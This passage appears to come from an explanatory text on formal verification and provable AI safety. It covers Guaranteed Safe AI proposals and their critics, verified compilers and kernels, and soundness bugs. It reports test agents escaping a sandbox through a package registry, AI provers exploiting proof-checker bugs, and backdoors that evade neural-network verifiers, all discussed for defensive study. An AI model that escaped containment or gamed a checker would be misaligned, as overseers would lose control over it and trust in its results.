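For the language model itself, sampling is the realistic choice. The shop could use it to estimate how many customers get a wrong or unhelpful answer, compare two models before switching, or decide how many staff it needs to correct mistakes. It could also use conformal calibration to decide which conversations to pass to a person, as long as it treats this as a way to divide up work and not as protection against fraud.

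A proof becomes realistic if the shop adds a small network of its own. Suppose this network estimates fraud risk from five numbers, including the order price, the days since delivery and the number of earlier refunds. The shop could try to prove that, within the permitted input ranges, the estimated risk never falls when the number of earlier refunds rises. With five inputs and a few hundred neurons, the network would be about as large as the aircraft networks in VNN-COMP.

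If the shop runs an open model, it could also use the method of Wadhwa and colleagues on short, fixed replies. When the shop uses a standard prompt to request the answer "refund", "exchange" or "ask a person", the tree of likely replies is small, and the shop could bound the chance of any other reply. The shop would need a new calculation for each customer message.

None of this should replace the monitor for rules 1 and 2. A failure rate of 0.1% might be acceptable for clumsy replies, but a customer who finds the one message in a thousand that produces an excessive refund can send it again.

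## Connecting the proof to the real world

The shop wants a guarantee about its bank account, but a monitor that keeps s at or below 1,000 only guarantees the value of a variable. To extend that guarantee to the account, we have to assume that every permitted call moves exactly the requested amount, that no money leaves by another route, and that the day begins at the same time for the bank and the monitor. Such assumptions make up a *world model*, the mathematical description of the environment that a proof about real effects relies on.

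Any of them can fail. Suppose the monitor permits 1,000 euros in payments late on Monday night and another 1,000 on Tuesday, and the bank books all of it on Tuesday. The proof about s is still correct, but 2,000 euros have left the account in one day.

This problem remains even if every question about the program is decidable. For example, an agent might look up each complaint in a ten-row table, answer "refund" or "refuse", and stop. We can list everything it will ever do, but we still can't prove that it harms nobody, because we have no precise definition of harm and the effect of a refusal depends on facts outside the table, such as whether the customer needed the money for rent.

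### Demanding proofs from systems nobody trusts

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose using proofs to control AI systems far more capable than people. Such a system might deceive an inspector or bribe a guard, but it can't prove a false theorem. People could therefore accept code and designs from a system they don't trust, as in generate-and-check.

The proposal extends proof-carrying code to machines. A *provable contract* is secure hardware that checks a proof or a cryptographic signature before it lets a device act. In one example, terrorists want an AI system to design a virus, have a laboratory make it and spread it with drones. The design system would reject any design without a proof that it is safe for humans. The DNA synthesiser and the drones would also require proofs, and the processors would run only certified programs. People would write the specifications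 with AI help. AI systems would write the code and the proofs, but not the proof checker. Tegmark and Omohundro expect most deployed programs to be ordinary code, because they consider the inner workings of language models too messy to verify. Neural networks would discover the algorithms, and other tools would translate them into code.

Tegmark and Omohundro call provably safe systems the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence. Their argument uses Gödel's completeness theorem, which states that whatever is true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. They reason that because computers have finitely many states, if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and a powerful system may find it.

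For a fully described finite machine, the first step holds because checking every state is itself a proof, though the check might take longer than the universe will last. If the number of states is unlimited, the first step fails, because the theorem then shows only that the property fails in some mathematical structure, which may not be the actual machine. The second step is a guess about search, since a flaw may be as hard to find as a proof. The whole argument is about the machine as described, so it can't show that the description matches the hardware.

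### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), whose seventeen authors include Tegmark and Omohundro, proposes a broader framework with three parts. A world model describes how the AI system's outputs affect the world, and a specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The guarantee may be a proof or a bound on the probability of a violation.

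They grade each part by how much safety it would provide if somebody managed to build it:

| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Trained black-box simulator | Intuitions of human judges | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | Learned causal models, tested against human-made ones | Natural language, interpreted by a black-box AI | Standard set of tests |
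| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written, for limited properties | Randomised tests from templates |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physics | Logic that includes learned concepts | Automated search for failures, from outside |
| 5 | None, because the specification covers all possible worlds | Parts written by AI and audited by people | The same search, using internal states |
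| 6 | | Hand-written, for comprehensive properties | Sampling that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in all contexts | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | The same, with a known limit on what remains uncovered |
| 9 | | | Sound bound on the probability of failure, or a proof |
| 10 | | | The same, short enough for people to read |

Dalrymple and colleagues count only verifiers at levels 8 to 10 as strong. The shop's monitor for rule 1 has a level-10 proof, a level-3 specification and a world model that a person can audit in a few minutes. A high level for one of these parts doesn't make up for a low level for another, so a level-10 proof guarantees little if the specification is wrong or the proof relies on a bad simulator.

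In this framework, a model can describe a person by a set of possible behaviours, so it doesn't have to predict exactly what they will do. The verifier then has to prove that the specification holds for every behaviour in the set. The payment loop's proof already works this way, because it allows `next_request()` to return any order and any number. Such a description is a *sound over-approximation* if it includes everything the real person or thing might do, and perhaps more. But if the set is very wide, the verifier may be unable to prove anything useful. If the model allows customers to do anything, including lie convincingly about a lost parcel, no refund policy can provably pay all honest claims and no false ones.

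Dalrymple and colleagues also allow for errors in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps should hold in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)^n.

With ε = 0.1% a day, the guarantee for a year is 0.999^365, or about 69%. The proof doesn't supply ε. By the rule of three from the previous section, the shop would need about 3,000 days (more than eight years) without a model error to support ε = 0.1%. It would also have to assume that the days are alike.

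### Bounding the probability of harm

A single world model may be wrong, so in 2024 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed keeping many theories and bounding the probability of harm across all the plausible ones. Suppose the shop has 100 theories about its customers and its bank, one of them true, and gives each a weight of 1%. After every observation, it updates the weights by Bayes' rule, which shifts weight towards the theories that predicted the observation better.

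Unlucky observations can lower the true theory's weight, but rarely by much. The weight starts at 1%, so its reciprocal starts at 100. When the true theory generates the observations, this reciprocal doesn't rise on average. A positive quantity that doesn't rise on average has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching twenty times its starting value, which here is 2,000. The true theory's weight therefore has at least a 95% chance of always staying above 1/2,000, or 0.05%.

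The shop can ignore theories with a probability below 0.05% and, before each action, find the highest probability of harm under any remaining theory. If it permits an action only when that figure is below one in a million, the risk under the true theory is also below one in a million, except in the 5% of cases where the shop has, by bad luck, ruled out the true theory.

Unlike the sampling estimates in the previous section, this bound doesn't require future cases to resemble past ones, since a theory may describe a changing world. It does require the true theory to be on the list and every theory to define harm. A long list may also contain a theory that fits the data too well to be ruled out but predicts harm from almost every action, so the shop blocks nearly everything. Dalrymple and colleagues note that the exact calculation is usually intractable and hope to approximate it with neural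 networks.

### From symbols to outcomes

Nora Ammann, a co-author of the framework, answered its critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). The two critiques she names as most substantive are Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) and *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk by Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used testing library for Python.

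Dickson's basic objection is that proofs apply to symbols and not to the world. Engineers used formal verification to show that certain programming errors would not cause failures in the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about 20% of the risk to software. Perfect software would therefore lower the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%. Makers of self-driving cars also use formal methods, but none offers a proof that its cars won't crash.

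Dickson describes the framework's supporters as promising a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe replied that this misrepresents them, because a specification can permit a small probability of harm. That answers the charge of demanding perfection, but leaves open where a trustworthy probability would come from if the model is rough.

Jilk gives an example of how a proof about an agent's decisions may not cover their effects. Developers give an agent a component that is supposed to report whether the next action is good or bad, but they write it to always report "good". They can easily prove that it never reports "bad", but this doesn't show that the agent's actions are good, because the rest of the agent determines what happens. More serious designs have a milder form of the same fault. If developers define killing by a list of weapons and poisons, an agent that gains from a death can use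 a method missing from the list. If they instead forbid the agent to cause a death, they must define "cause".

Jilk's conclusion applies only to general AI and to claims of certainty. In a narrow, regulated domain, the symbols may correspond closely to the world. The shop's `refund` function is an example, because the bank has agreed in advance what a payment order does.

### Biology, physics and people

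Dickson argues that the most worrying dangers are also the hardest to model. Tegmark and Omohundro, for example, want DNA synthesis machines to make only designs that are proven safe for humans. Such a proof would have to cover a body of about 36 trillion cells and infections that may take years to show their effects. In 2022, researchers simulated one minimal cell, of two billion atoms, for 20 minutes of its life. Hatfield-Dodds says Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal asks for something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

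Defenders reply that the machine can check a narrower question. Dalrymple and colleagues mention synthesisers that provably can't make *certain* pathogens, which requires only a comparison with a list. This is a good answer for that device, but it supports only a narrower claim. A new virus that isn't on the list would pass, and so might a listed one that somebody orders in short pieces from several suppliers. The reply also doesn't work for another of their examples, an AI system that would verify, for any given sequence, that its risk of harmful uses stays below a bound, because that would need a model of how molecules cause disease.

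Even a perfect model needs data to start from. Dickson points out that mapping about a millionth of a human brain produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, a whole brain would take 1.4 million petabytes. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a molecule's toxicity can't be determined from physics alone, because it depends on the state of human cells. They propose to infer such facts from observations and to allow for what remains unknown.

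*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who warns that a safety proof based on current physics may lose its relevance when physicists next revise their theories. Omohundro thinks this is unlikely to matter. He cites the physicist Sean Carroll to argue that known physics already covers everyday life, up to energies of about 10^11 electronvolts, while a chemical bond involves fewer than 10.

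Other participants in the discussion objected that nobody can calculate everyday events from those laws, so engineers use approximations that they have fitted to measurements. Omohundro answered that a proof needn't simulate anything. If a mass m hangs on an ideal spring of stiffness k, its energy

E = ½mv² + ½kx²

stays constant. The displacement x can therefore never exceed √(2E/k), however long the spring moves. The proof takes one line and covers all future time. The exchange ended near agreement. A critic doubted that a brain-sized neural network has any such convenient law, and Omohundro conceded that its detailed behaviour would be hard to predict, but said that we can still prove it stays within constraints imposed from outside.

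Human psychology is even harder to formalize. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asks how anyone would write a sound over-approximation of it, or a specification that an AI system won't exploit it. One suggestion is to let an AI system influence people's minds only by achieving goals agreed in advance. Critics replied that a malicious system could still manipulate people by choosing how it achieves those goals.

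The same difficulty arises in software. A programmer can try to prove that a program meets its specification. But to prove that the program never triggers a bug in someone else's database through a series of harmless-looking requests, the programmer would need a description of every database the program might contact, including the bugs nobody has found yet.

### Who builds the model, and for which machine

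Hatfield-Dodds objects that a world model only moves the problem, because somebody must still show that the model matches reality. He would rather spend that effort listing the threats and examining each one directly. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every method of making AI safe depends on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. Both are right, since critics can challenge an assumption more easily once it is written down, but writing it down doesn't make it more likely to be true.

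Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, then sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. But the system's own model may be unreadable, in which case people couldn't audit it. Proving safety is also a larger task than carrying out an attack, because a proof has to cover every plan that might work, while an attacker needs to predict only one that does.

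A second objection from Hatfield-Dodds concerns the AI system itself. The weights of even a small language model are far beyond what verification tools can handle, and results about exact real numbers may not apply to the rounded numbers that computers use. The framework avoids part of this problem by verifying the system's outputs instead of its weights. Tegmark and Omohundro would replace the network with verified code, and they expect no loss of performance because a network's advantage lies in learning, not in execution. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that such code can compete on the tasks machine learning does best. He adds that restricting AI to harmless tools isn't stable, since anyone can put a tool in a loop, ask it for the best next action and carry that action out.

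Dickson doubts that AI will remove the obstacles in time. He accepts that it will help find proofs, but argues that the missing parts are models and data. Experts have already spent millions of hours on these, and in his view AI systems at the level of human experts would only add more hours. Omohundro predicted in 2024 that AI theorem provers would soon reach the level of a human PhD and transform the field. AI systems have become much better at finding proofs, as the benchmarks and mathematics releases in an earlier section show. But Dickson and Omohundro already agreed that AI would help with proofs, and this progress doesn't resolve Dickson's concern about models and data.

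His last objection is that a buyer can't tell whether a machine matches the one described in the proof. It may have a manufacturing fault or a hidden back door, and someone who uses a chatbot over the internet can't inspect the machine. Dickson expects such proofs to require continuous physical inspections. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest hardware that detects tampering and erases its cryptographic keys, but they list provable tamper detection as an unsolved problem. The shop is in a better position with its monitor because it can install the program itself.

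### Common ground, and ARIA's programme

The two sides agree on more than the titles of their papers suggest. Hatfield-Dodds is broadly in favour of using AI to write verified software, as long as nobody treats this as a substitute for other safety work. Dickson wants engineers to keep verifying the code that runs power plants and water treatment. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* dismisses most of the plan but considers software security worth saving. For their part, Dalrymple and colleagues describe their approach as one part of a portfolio and expect early benefits from narrow devices, such as a machine that nobody can log in to without the correct credentials. (A thief with a stolen password has the correct credentials, so even this specification needs care.)

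The largest attempt to put the framework into practice, the Safeguarded AI programme, has moved towards this common ground. The programme belongs to the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, and Dalrymple led it at first. It started with a thesis in early 2024. Ammann recalls in *Safeguarded AI* that the aim was to demonstrate that the most advanced AI can deliver economic value in business and in safety-critical domains.

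One part of the programme was to develop the machine learning that the full method needs. DevelopmentAid's *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025) lists a budget of £18 million for its second phase, which would have gone to a single team. ARIA stopped the selection shortly before the deadline. It explained in November 2025 that the programme's leaders expected to choose no team, because they thought ordinary progress at AI companies would soon supply many of the same capabilities (ARIA, 2025).

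The money and effort moved to mathematical tools. By late 2026, Ammann was programme director and Dalrymple had become technical adviser. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes a revised thesis that focuses on a broader set of tools for mathematical assurance and their use in cybersecurity. It also mentions work with industrial partners to cut costs and deliver more medicines on time. ARIA plans to turn the tools the programme has built into open infrastructure, which is likely to be used first in cybersecurity and microelectronics.

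ARIA says that the core mission is unchanged, but the first uses are for programs and circuits, which have precise descriptions that engineers wrote themselves. Success there would support the claim about verified software that both sides accept, but would show little about whether anyone can model a human body or a society.

### A proof about aircraft

The best evidence for proofs about the physical world comes from *hybrid systems*, in which quantities such as height and speed change continuously while a program makes discrete decisions. No algorithm can determine, for every hybrid system, whether it ever reaches a given state, because a continuous quantity can serve as unlimited memory. For example, a tank filled to the level 1/2^n stores the whole number n, and halving the level adds one to n. Two such tanks are enough to simulate any Turing machine, so an algorithm that worked for every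 hybrid system would solve the halting problem.

People have nevertheless proved facts about particular hybrid systems. The US Federal Aviation Administration developed ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. It looks up its advice in a large table that an optimisation program computed, and nobody designed that table with a proof in mind. In 2015, Jean-Baptiste Jeannin, André Platzer and colleagues analysed the system with a theorem prover for hybrid systems, aiming to rule out near-collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

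A simplified case shows how the argument works. Two aircraft fly level at the same height and approach each other at 800 feet per second. The system tells one pilot to climb at 25 feet per second, and the pilot accelerates upwards at 8 feet per second squared, about a quarter of gravity. Reaching the full rate takes about 3 seconds and costs 25²/(2 × 8) ≈ 39 feet compared with climbing at the full rate from the start. From then on, the vertical gap after t seconds is

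25t − 39 feet.

If the aircraft are 12,500 feet apart horizontally when the advice comes, they take (12,500 − 500)/800 = 15 seconds to come within 500 feet. The vertical gap is then 336 feet and still growing, so they never have a near-collision. If they are only 4,500 feet apart, they take 5 seconds, the vertical gap reaches only 86 feet, and the advice comes too late.

Jeannin and colleagues proved a general version, which covers infinitely many encounters. For each kind of advice, they derived a condition on the distance, heights and speeds, and proved that when it holds, a pilot who follows the advice will avoid a near-collision. They then checked the advice in the actual table against these conditions and found situations in which it conflicted with the theorem. ACAS X was still under development at the time, and the team worked with its developers.

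The theorem assumes that the other aircraft keeps its course and vertical speed, that the pilot responds within a stated delay and with at least a stated acceleration, and that the measured positions are correct. Advice that conflicts with the theorem doesn't always lead to a collision, since the system may change its advice moments later. An extended version of the analysis covers such follow-up advice.

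This is strong evidence against the claims that undecidability rules out proofs about physical systems and that such proofs teach engineers nothing about the world. It doesn't refute Dickson, because a few numbers and school mechanics are enough to describe how two aircraft move, and everyone agrees what a near-collision is. Misinformation and new viruses have no such simple description or agreed definition.

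### Deciding up to a small error

To store any whole number n, the tank needs a level exact to infinitely many digits. In a real tank, a ripple would destroy the number. In 2012, Sicun Gao, Jeremy Avigad and Edmund Clarke used this difference between mathematics and reality to formulate a decidable question.

Suppose m is the smallest safety margin, in feet, over all encounters in some bounded range and over the next minute. We want to know whether m is above zero. If m is exactly zero, no calculation with finite precision may ever settle the matter, because each result could be a little too high or too low. So we choose a tolerance δ, say one foot, and calculate m with an error of less than half a foot:

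- If the result is at least 0.5, then m is above 0, and the system is safe.
- If the result is below 0.5, then m is below 1, so the system is either unsafe or within one foot of being unsafe.

The algorithm always returns one of the two answers, and the answer it returns is true. When m lies between 0 and 1, both answers are true and the algorithm may return either. Gao, Avigad and Clarke proved that this kind of question is decidable for any δ above zero, provided that every variable has a bounded range and that a computer can approximate the functions to any desired precision. Exponentials, sines and the solutions of many differential equations qualify. The result therefore does not depend on Tarski's open problem, whereas the exact verification of sigmoid networks does.

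An engineer loses little by this, because a design that becomes unsafe when an aircraft is one foot lower than planned isn't a good design. The second answer is therefore a reason to change it. But the method can take exponential time, and it covers only a bounded period. To prove that a system never becomes unsafe, we still need an argument like the growing gap between the aircraft or the constant energy of the spring.

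### Checking that reality still fits the model

A proof about a model applies to the real system as long as the system behaves as the model allows. ModelPlex, a method that Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer published in 2014, turns this condition into a check that runs during operation. It derives from the model a formula that compares two successive measurements. If the formula is true, the model permits the observed change. The derivation is itself proved correct, so engineers don't have to guess which quantities to watch.

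In the two-aircraft example, the check would compare the measured heights and speeds with the model each second. If the model assumes that the other aircraft stays level and it starts to climb, the measurements no longer fit and the guarantee no longer applies. A fallback then has to take over early enough, even though the check detects a deviation only after it has begun. The safety argument must allow for this delay and for sensor errors.

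Dalrymple and colleagues want similar checks for AI systems, with a trustworthy backup that can take over. They also suggest letting a system run only for a limited time before it must be verified again. The proof shows that the system is safe if the model holds, and the checks are used to look for signs that it doesn't. Another commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* approves of monitoring during operation but considers it pointless for anyone who believes they have a guarantee, which overlooks that the guarantee is conditional.

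### What the shop can write down

The shop can connect rule 1 to the real world quite closely. It first has to define which day a payment counts toward, for example the day on which the monitor permits it. Under that definition, the 2,000 euros that the bank booked on Tuesday did not break the rule. If the shop is mainly concerned about its balance, it can set a lower limit. The world model consists of a few statements about the bank's interface: one call leads to at most one payment, the payment is for exactly the stated amount in euros, and only the monitor holds the password for the account.

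The shop can also test this model every night by comparing the bank's list of payments with the monitor's list of permitted ones. A payment that appears only on the bank's list would show that money can leave by another route, and the shop should then stop all refunds until it finds the cause. This check limits the damage to about a day, though it can't recover money already paid out.

"Treat customers fairly" is harder to capture in a precise rule. The shop might try requiring that two customers with the same complaint about the same product receive the same refund. This rule is precise but conflicts with rule 1. If the agent has already paid out 990 euros today, the next customer with a valid claim for 20 euros gets nothing, even though an identical claim succeeded this morning. The rule also lets the agent refuse everybody. Two complaints are hardly ever the same, so somebody has to decide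 which differences matter.

A measurable stand-in, such as equal refund rates in every postal district, can also stop working once it becomes a target. Dalrymple and colleagues warn of this tendency, known as Goodhart's law. An agent under pressure to equalise the rates could refuse valid claims in one district and pay doubtful ones in another.

The shop can still write down parts of its idea of fairness, such as a ban on using a customer's name or address in the decision, or a right to have a person review every refusal. It can verify the first by giving the program that decides on refunds no access to those fields, though a customer's writing style may reveal some of the same information. It can also prove that every refusal enters a review queue, but not that the reviewer will be fair.

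## Checking the tools and assumptions behind a finished proof

Even with a correct world model, the proof that refunds stay within 1,000 euros can fail in practice. It relies on the program that checked it, the compiler that translated the monitor into machine code, the processor that runs the code, and the software that passes requests in and payments out. The *trusted base* is everything that must be right for a proof to hold in practice. Kang and Kim (2026) argue in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* that a proof of safety moves the risk elsewhere rather than removing it completely.

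Someone who has to judge a claimed guarantee can check six parts of the trusted base:

| Part | What a fault looks like | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem | It leaves out something the shop needs, such as a ban on refunding an order twice | Break the program on purpose and see whether the proof still passes |
| Assumptions | A second program also has the password for the bank account | Write out every assumption and test each one |
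| Checker | It accepts a proof of a false statement | Give it a bad proof of 0 = 1, and run a second checker that other people wrote |
| Compiler | The machine code does something different from the source code | Use several compilers and compare the results |
| Hardware | Numbers overflow or lose digits | Test extreme values and compare different machines |
| Unverified code at the edges | It cuts a message in half or delivers it twice | Cut, repeat and delay messages, and crash the program between two steps |

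### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) searched for bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems with machine-checked proofs. Each system must keep copies of the same data consistent across several servers. They found 16 bugs: 11 in the interface code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk, 3 in the verification tools and 2 in specifications.

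Nine of the interface bugs made servers crash or hang. Verdi's server treated each network read as a complete request, and crashed when only part of one had arrived. It also treated spaces and line breaks in a client's text as separators between commands, so a client could hide a second command inside the first. If the shop's monitor had this bug, a customer could enter a refund request in the name field.

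One crash happened in code that Verdi's developers had generated from a verified program. A function ran out of memory when a server fell more than 500,000 requests behind. The proof was correct, but it didn't cover memory use.

IronFleet's program carried out each request only once, but its specification didn't require this. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to turn this feature off, and the verifier still accepted the program. The developers replied that they knew about the gap and did not consider it a bug. In a payment service, however, the same gap would allow a repeated message to cause a second refund.

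The worst tool bug was in the script that ran IronFleet's verifier. When the underlying prover crashed, the script read "0 errors" in the output and ignored the crash message that followed. It then accepted every program, even one that asserted `false`. Anyone can test for this kind of fault by giving the tools a false claim.

The interfaces, specifications and auxiliary tools are typically only a few hundred lines long, so they can be tested thoroughly. Fonseca and colleagues built a toolkit that repeats and reorders network packets, causes disk errors and checks the verification tools. It detects 13 of the 16 bugs.

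An edge can also be a route out of the system. Kang and Kim report that in July 2026, agents OpenAI was testing in an isolated environment got out through the environment's package registry, the one component with limited internet access. OpenAI had tested the environment beforehand but had no proof that the agents couldn't leave.

Studies of AI-written verified code have mostly found faults in the formal statements. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) describes 23 faulty entries that AI provers exposed in two benchmarks while attempting the tasks. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) reports 399 proven issues in Lean benchmarks.

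### Bugs in proof checkers

Generate-and-check protects against a bad model only if the checker is sound. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) describes soundness bugs in Lean's kernel as rare. Such a bug lets someone prove the proposition False, and therefore any other proposition.

Lean's developers fixed several of these bugs in the summer of 2026. Patrick Hulin found one with the help of the language model GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Lean (2026). An attacker could exploit it only by running hostile code in the same process as the kernel, so it didn't affect people who checked proofs with Comparator.

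On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that contained no `sorry` but relied on a more serious bug, in the kernel. The conjecture, which is still open, is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and otherwise triple it and add one. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's argument to a short proof of False, and the developers pushed a fix within an hour, according to their account, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

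Comparator gave no protection this time. The separate checker nanoda didn't have the same bug, but Lean (2026) warns that a single proof can exploit one bug in the kernel and a different one in nanoda. Kumar demonstrated this with a nanoda bug that its developers had just fixed.

Lean fixed further bugs in a later release. An OpenAI agent built two exploits from the report of one bug, and nanoda rejected both. For another bug, both Lean and nanoda accepted the false proof. A second checker therefore helps, but we can't simply multiply the two checkers' small failure rates, because their failures aren't independent.

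The risk depends on where the proofs come from. A mathematician who writes an honest proof is unlikely to run into an obscure kernel bug, but an AI system that makes thousands of attempts and keeps whatever passes is more likely to find one, especially if it was rewarded in training for passing the checker.

A kernel bug doesn't invalidate proofs that never relied on the bug. Openwall (2026), a security site, recommends in an advisory that organisations re-check their proofs with the repaired kernel. They can do this automatically if they keep the proof files.

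The eBPF verifier has had soundness bugs too. In several cases, researchers found that it miscalculated the range of values a register could hold. Suppose it calculates that a register always contains 0, when the register can also contain 1. A program can multiply this value by 10,000 and use the result as an index into a small array. The verifier allows the access because it calculates the index as 0, but the program can read or overwrite kernel memory far outside the array. Attackers could use some of these bugs to take control of the computer. The verifier doesn't produce a proof that a second program could check, so users have to trust its analysis.

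### A verified compiler

CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that the machine code it generates behaves like the source program. Researchers tested it and ten other compilers with Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs, by compiling each program with several compilers and comparing the results. According to Fonseca and colleagues, the tests found more than 325 bugs, 11 of them in CompCert.

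Six of CompCert's bugs produced machine code that computed wrong results, and all six were in the unverified front end, which reads the source program. One program tested whether −1 was less than or equal to a value that was either 0 or 1. The result should have been true, but CompCert's code evaluated the test as false.

Two other test cases revealed an error in CompCert's formal description of the PowerPC processor. CompCert generated an instruction with the number −44,432 in a 16-bit field, which can hold nothing below −32,768. The description omitted this limit, so the proof didn't rule out the instruction. The assembler, which turns instructions into binary code, rejected it.

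In a post on Regehr's blog, a Csmith author similarly argues that to trust CompCert, we must either check its formal descriptions of C and the processor or keep comparing it with other compilers.

### What seL4's proofs cover, and what they cost

An operating-system kernel has unrestricted access to the hardware, so a single kernel bug can undermine every program on the computer. seL4 is a small kernel with unusually extensive proofs. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) describes proofs that its C code does what the specification requires, that the kernel enforces access rights and that, in suitable configurations, it prevents programs from learning each other's secrets. Another proof covers the machine code, so users of that version don't have to trust the compiler.

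The remaining assumptions fill a short list in seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*:

- About 340 lines of hand-written assembly code (on ARM processors) and 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct.
- The hardware works as its formal model describes, and the kernel manages the processor's caches properly.
- No device overwrites the kernel's memory directly.
- The logic is consistent, and the proof assistant checked this proof correctly.

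The confidentiality proof doesn't cover timing, so a program might still learn a secret by measuring how long an operation takes.

Klein and colleagues report that developing the seL4 kernel took 2.2 person-years and proving it correct took 20.5. About 9 of the 20.5 went into general tools and research, and Klein and colleagues estimate that a similar proof for a new kernel would take 6. The security proofs took another 4.1 person-years and the machine-code proof about 2. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, reports 200,000 lines of proof for 7,500 lines of verified C, or about 27 lines of proof per line of code.

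The shop's monitor has perhaps a few dozen lines, so its proof takes much less work. But if the monitor runs on Linux and keeps s in an ordinary database, its trusted base includes both, and they contain millions of lines of unverified code.

### Proofs about real numbers, computers that round

The proof about the monitor treats s and a as numbers of any size. Suppose a programmer rewrites the monitor to count in cents, in a language whose whole numbers have 32 bits. If s is 90,000 and a script requests 2,147,483,600 cents, the sum doesn't fit into 32 bits and typically wraps around to a negative number. That is below the limit, so the monitor permits a refund of more than 21 million euros.

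Neural networks have a similar problem that is harder to avoid. They normally use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. The 64-bit format can't represent 2^53 + 1, and the computer rounds it to 2^53. Therefore

(2^53 + 1) − 2^53 = 0, but (2^53 − 2^53) + 1 = 1.

The result depends on the order of the additions, and that order can change with the processor, the software or the number of images in a batch.

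Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) argue in *No Soundness in the Real World* that neural-network verifiers prove properties of a different network from the one people run. Sound verifiers allow for rounding in their own calculations, but their bounds are for a network computed in exact arithmetic, and networks in actual use round their results.

To demonstrate this, Szász and colleagues hid backdoors in a network that recognises handwritten digits. A few extra neurons compute sums like the one above and change the network's answers if the result matches a particular order of addition or number format. The network classified 98.11% of test images correctly with the backdoor inactive and 0.11% with it active. On one graphics processor, its accuracy was 0.11% when it handled images one at a time and 98.11% when it handled ten at once.

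They tested eight verifiers in ten configurations, including earlier members of the CROWN family, to which the VNN-COMP winner α,β-CROWN also belongs:

| What activates the backdoor | Configurations that detected it |
|---|---|
| A different number format | 0 of 10 |
| Order of additions, easiest version | 10 of 10 |
| Order of additions, harder version | 4 of 10 |
| Order of additions, hardest version | 0 of 10 |

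The hardest version adds 512 ones, then adds 2^53 and subtracts it. A verifier that follows this order gets 512 without rounding, so its range contains only that value. A computer that starts with 2^53 loses each 1 to rounding and ends with 0. None of the eight environments that Szász and colleagues tried used an order that activated this backdoor, but the verifiers' guarantees didn't rule out its activation.

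Running the verifier with more digits wouldn't help, because it would still analyse the exact network. Szász and colleagues don't provide a repaired verifier, but they suggest fixing the order of operations, the number format and the rounding rule, and making the verifier follow them exactly. They also mention fixed-point arithmetic, which keeps a set number of digits after the point and whose rounding error can be bounded.

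Another option is to leave a margin that covers every order. By a standard result in numerical analysis, the error from adding n numbers in the 64-bit format is at most about

(n − 1) · 2^−53 · (|x₁| + … + |xₙ|),

whatever the order, provided that nothing overflows. For 100 numbers whose sizes add up to 1,000, this is about 10^−11. For the 514 numbers in the hardest backdoor, it is about 1,026, which is enough to cover the gap between 512 and 0. A verifier could widen its range by this amount at every neuron, with a similar allowance for multiplications, and carry the wider range through the network. The bounds would be looser, and the verifier would need to know the lowest precision in use. For the shop's fraud network, this could prove that the computed risk never falls by more than a tiny amount when the number of earlier refunds rises, which is good enough.

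### What verification prevented

Most of the bugs found in verified systems were outside the parts that the proofs covered. Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for errors in three verified systems' protocols, which are hard to program, and found none. They also sampled 555 bugs that users and developers reported over one year in four unverified systems, and found twelve protocol bugs, with at least one in each system. They advise against comparing the totals because the unverified systems are larger, have more features and have had many more users.

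The compiler tests found the same pattern. Every other compiler had bugs in the middle stages, which transform and optimise the program, but CompCert had none there. After its main developer extended the verified part, the testers ran the new version for six years of processor time and found no compiled code that computed a wrong result.

Testing and early use had found 16 defects in seL4's C code before formal verification of the code began, and the verification found another 144. Most were simple mistakes such as typos, but many could have crashed the kernel or made it insecure.

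seL4 also reports no functional defects in the verified code since the proof's completion in 2009, although developers have found small ones in every class of unverified code. This is the project's own count, but it agrees with the two outside studies.

Fonseca and colleagues attribute their result to redundancy. A mistake in verified code goes unnoticed only if another mistake in the specification or the verifier hides it, whereas a mistake in the interface code can go unnoticed without a second mistake. The shop should therefore focus its testing on the code that reads requests, stores s and calls the bank.

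## Keeping a guarantee when the system changes

A guarantee applies to the system as it was when someone checked it. A few months later, the operator may be running a different model with new tools and a longer prompt. A proof still holds after such a change if none of its steps relied on the part that changed.

### Four kinds of change

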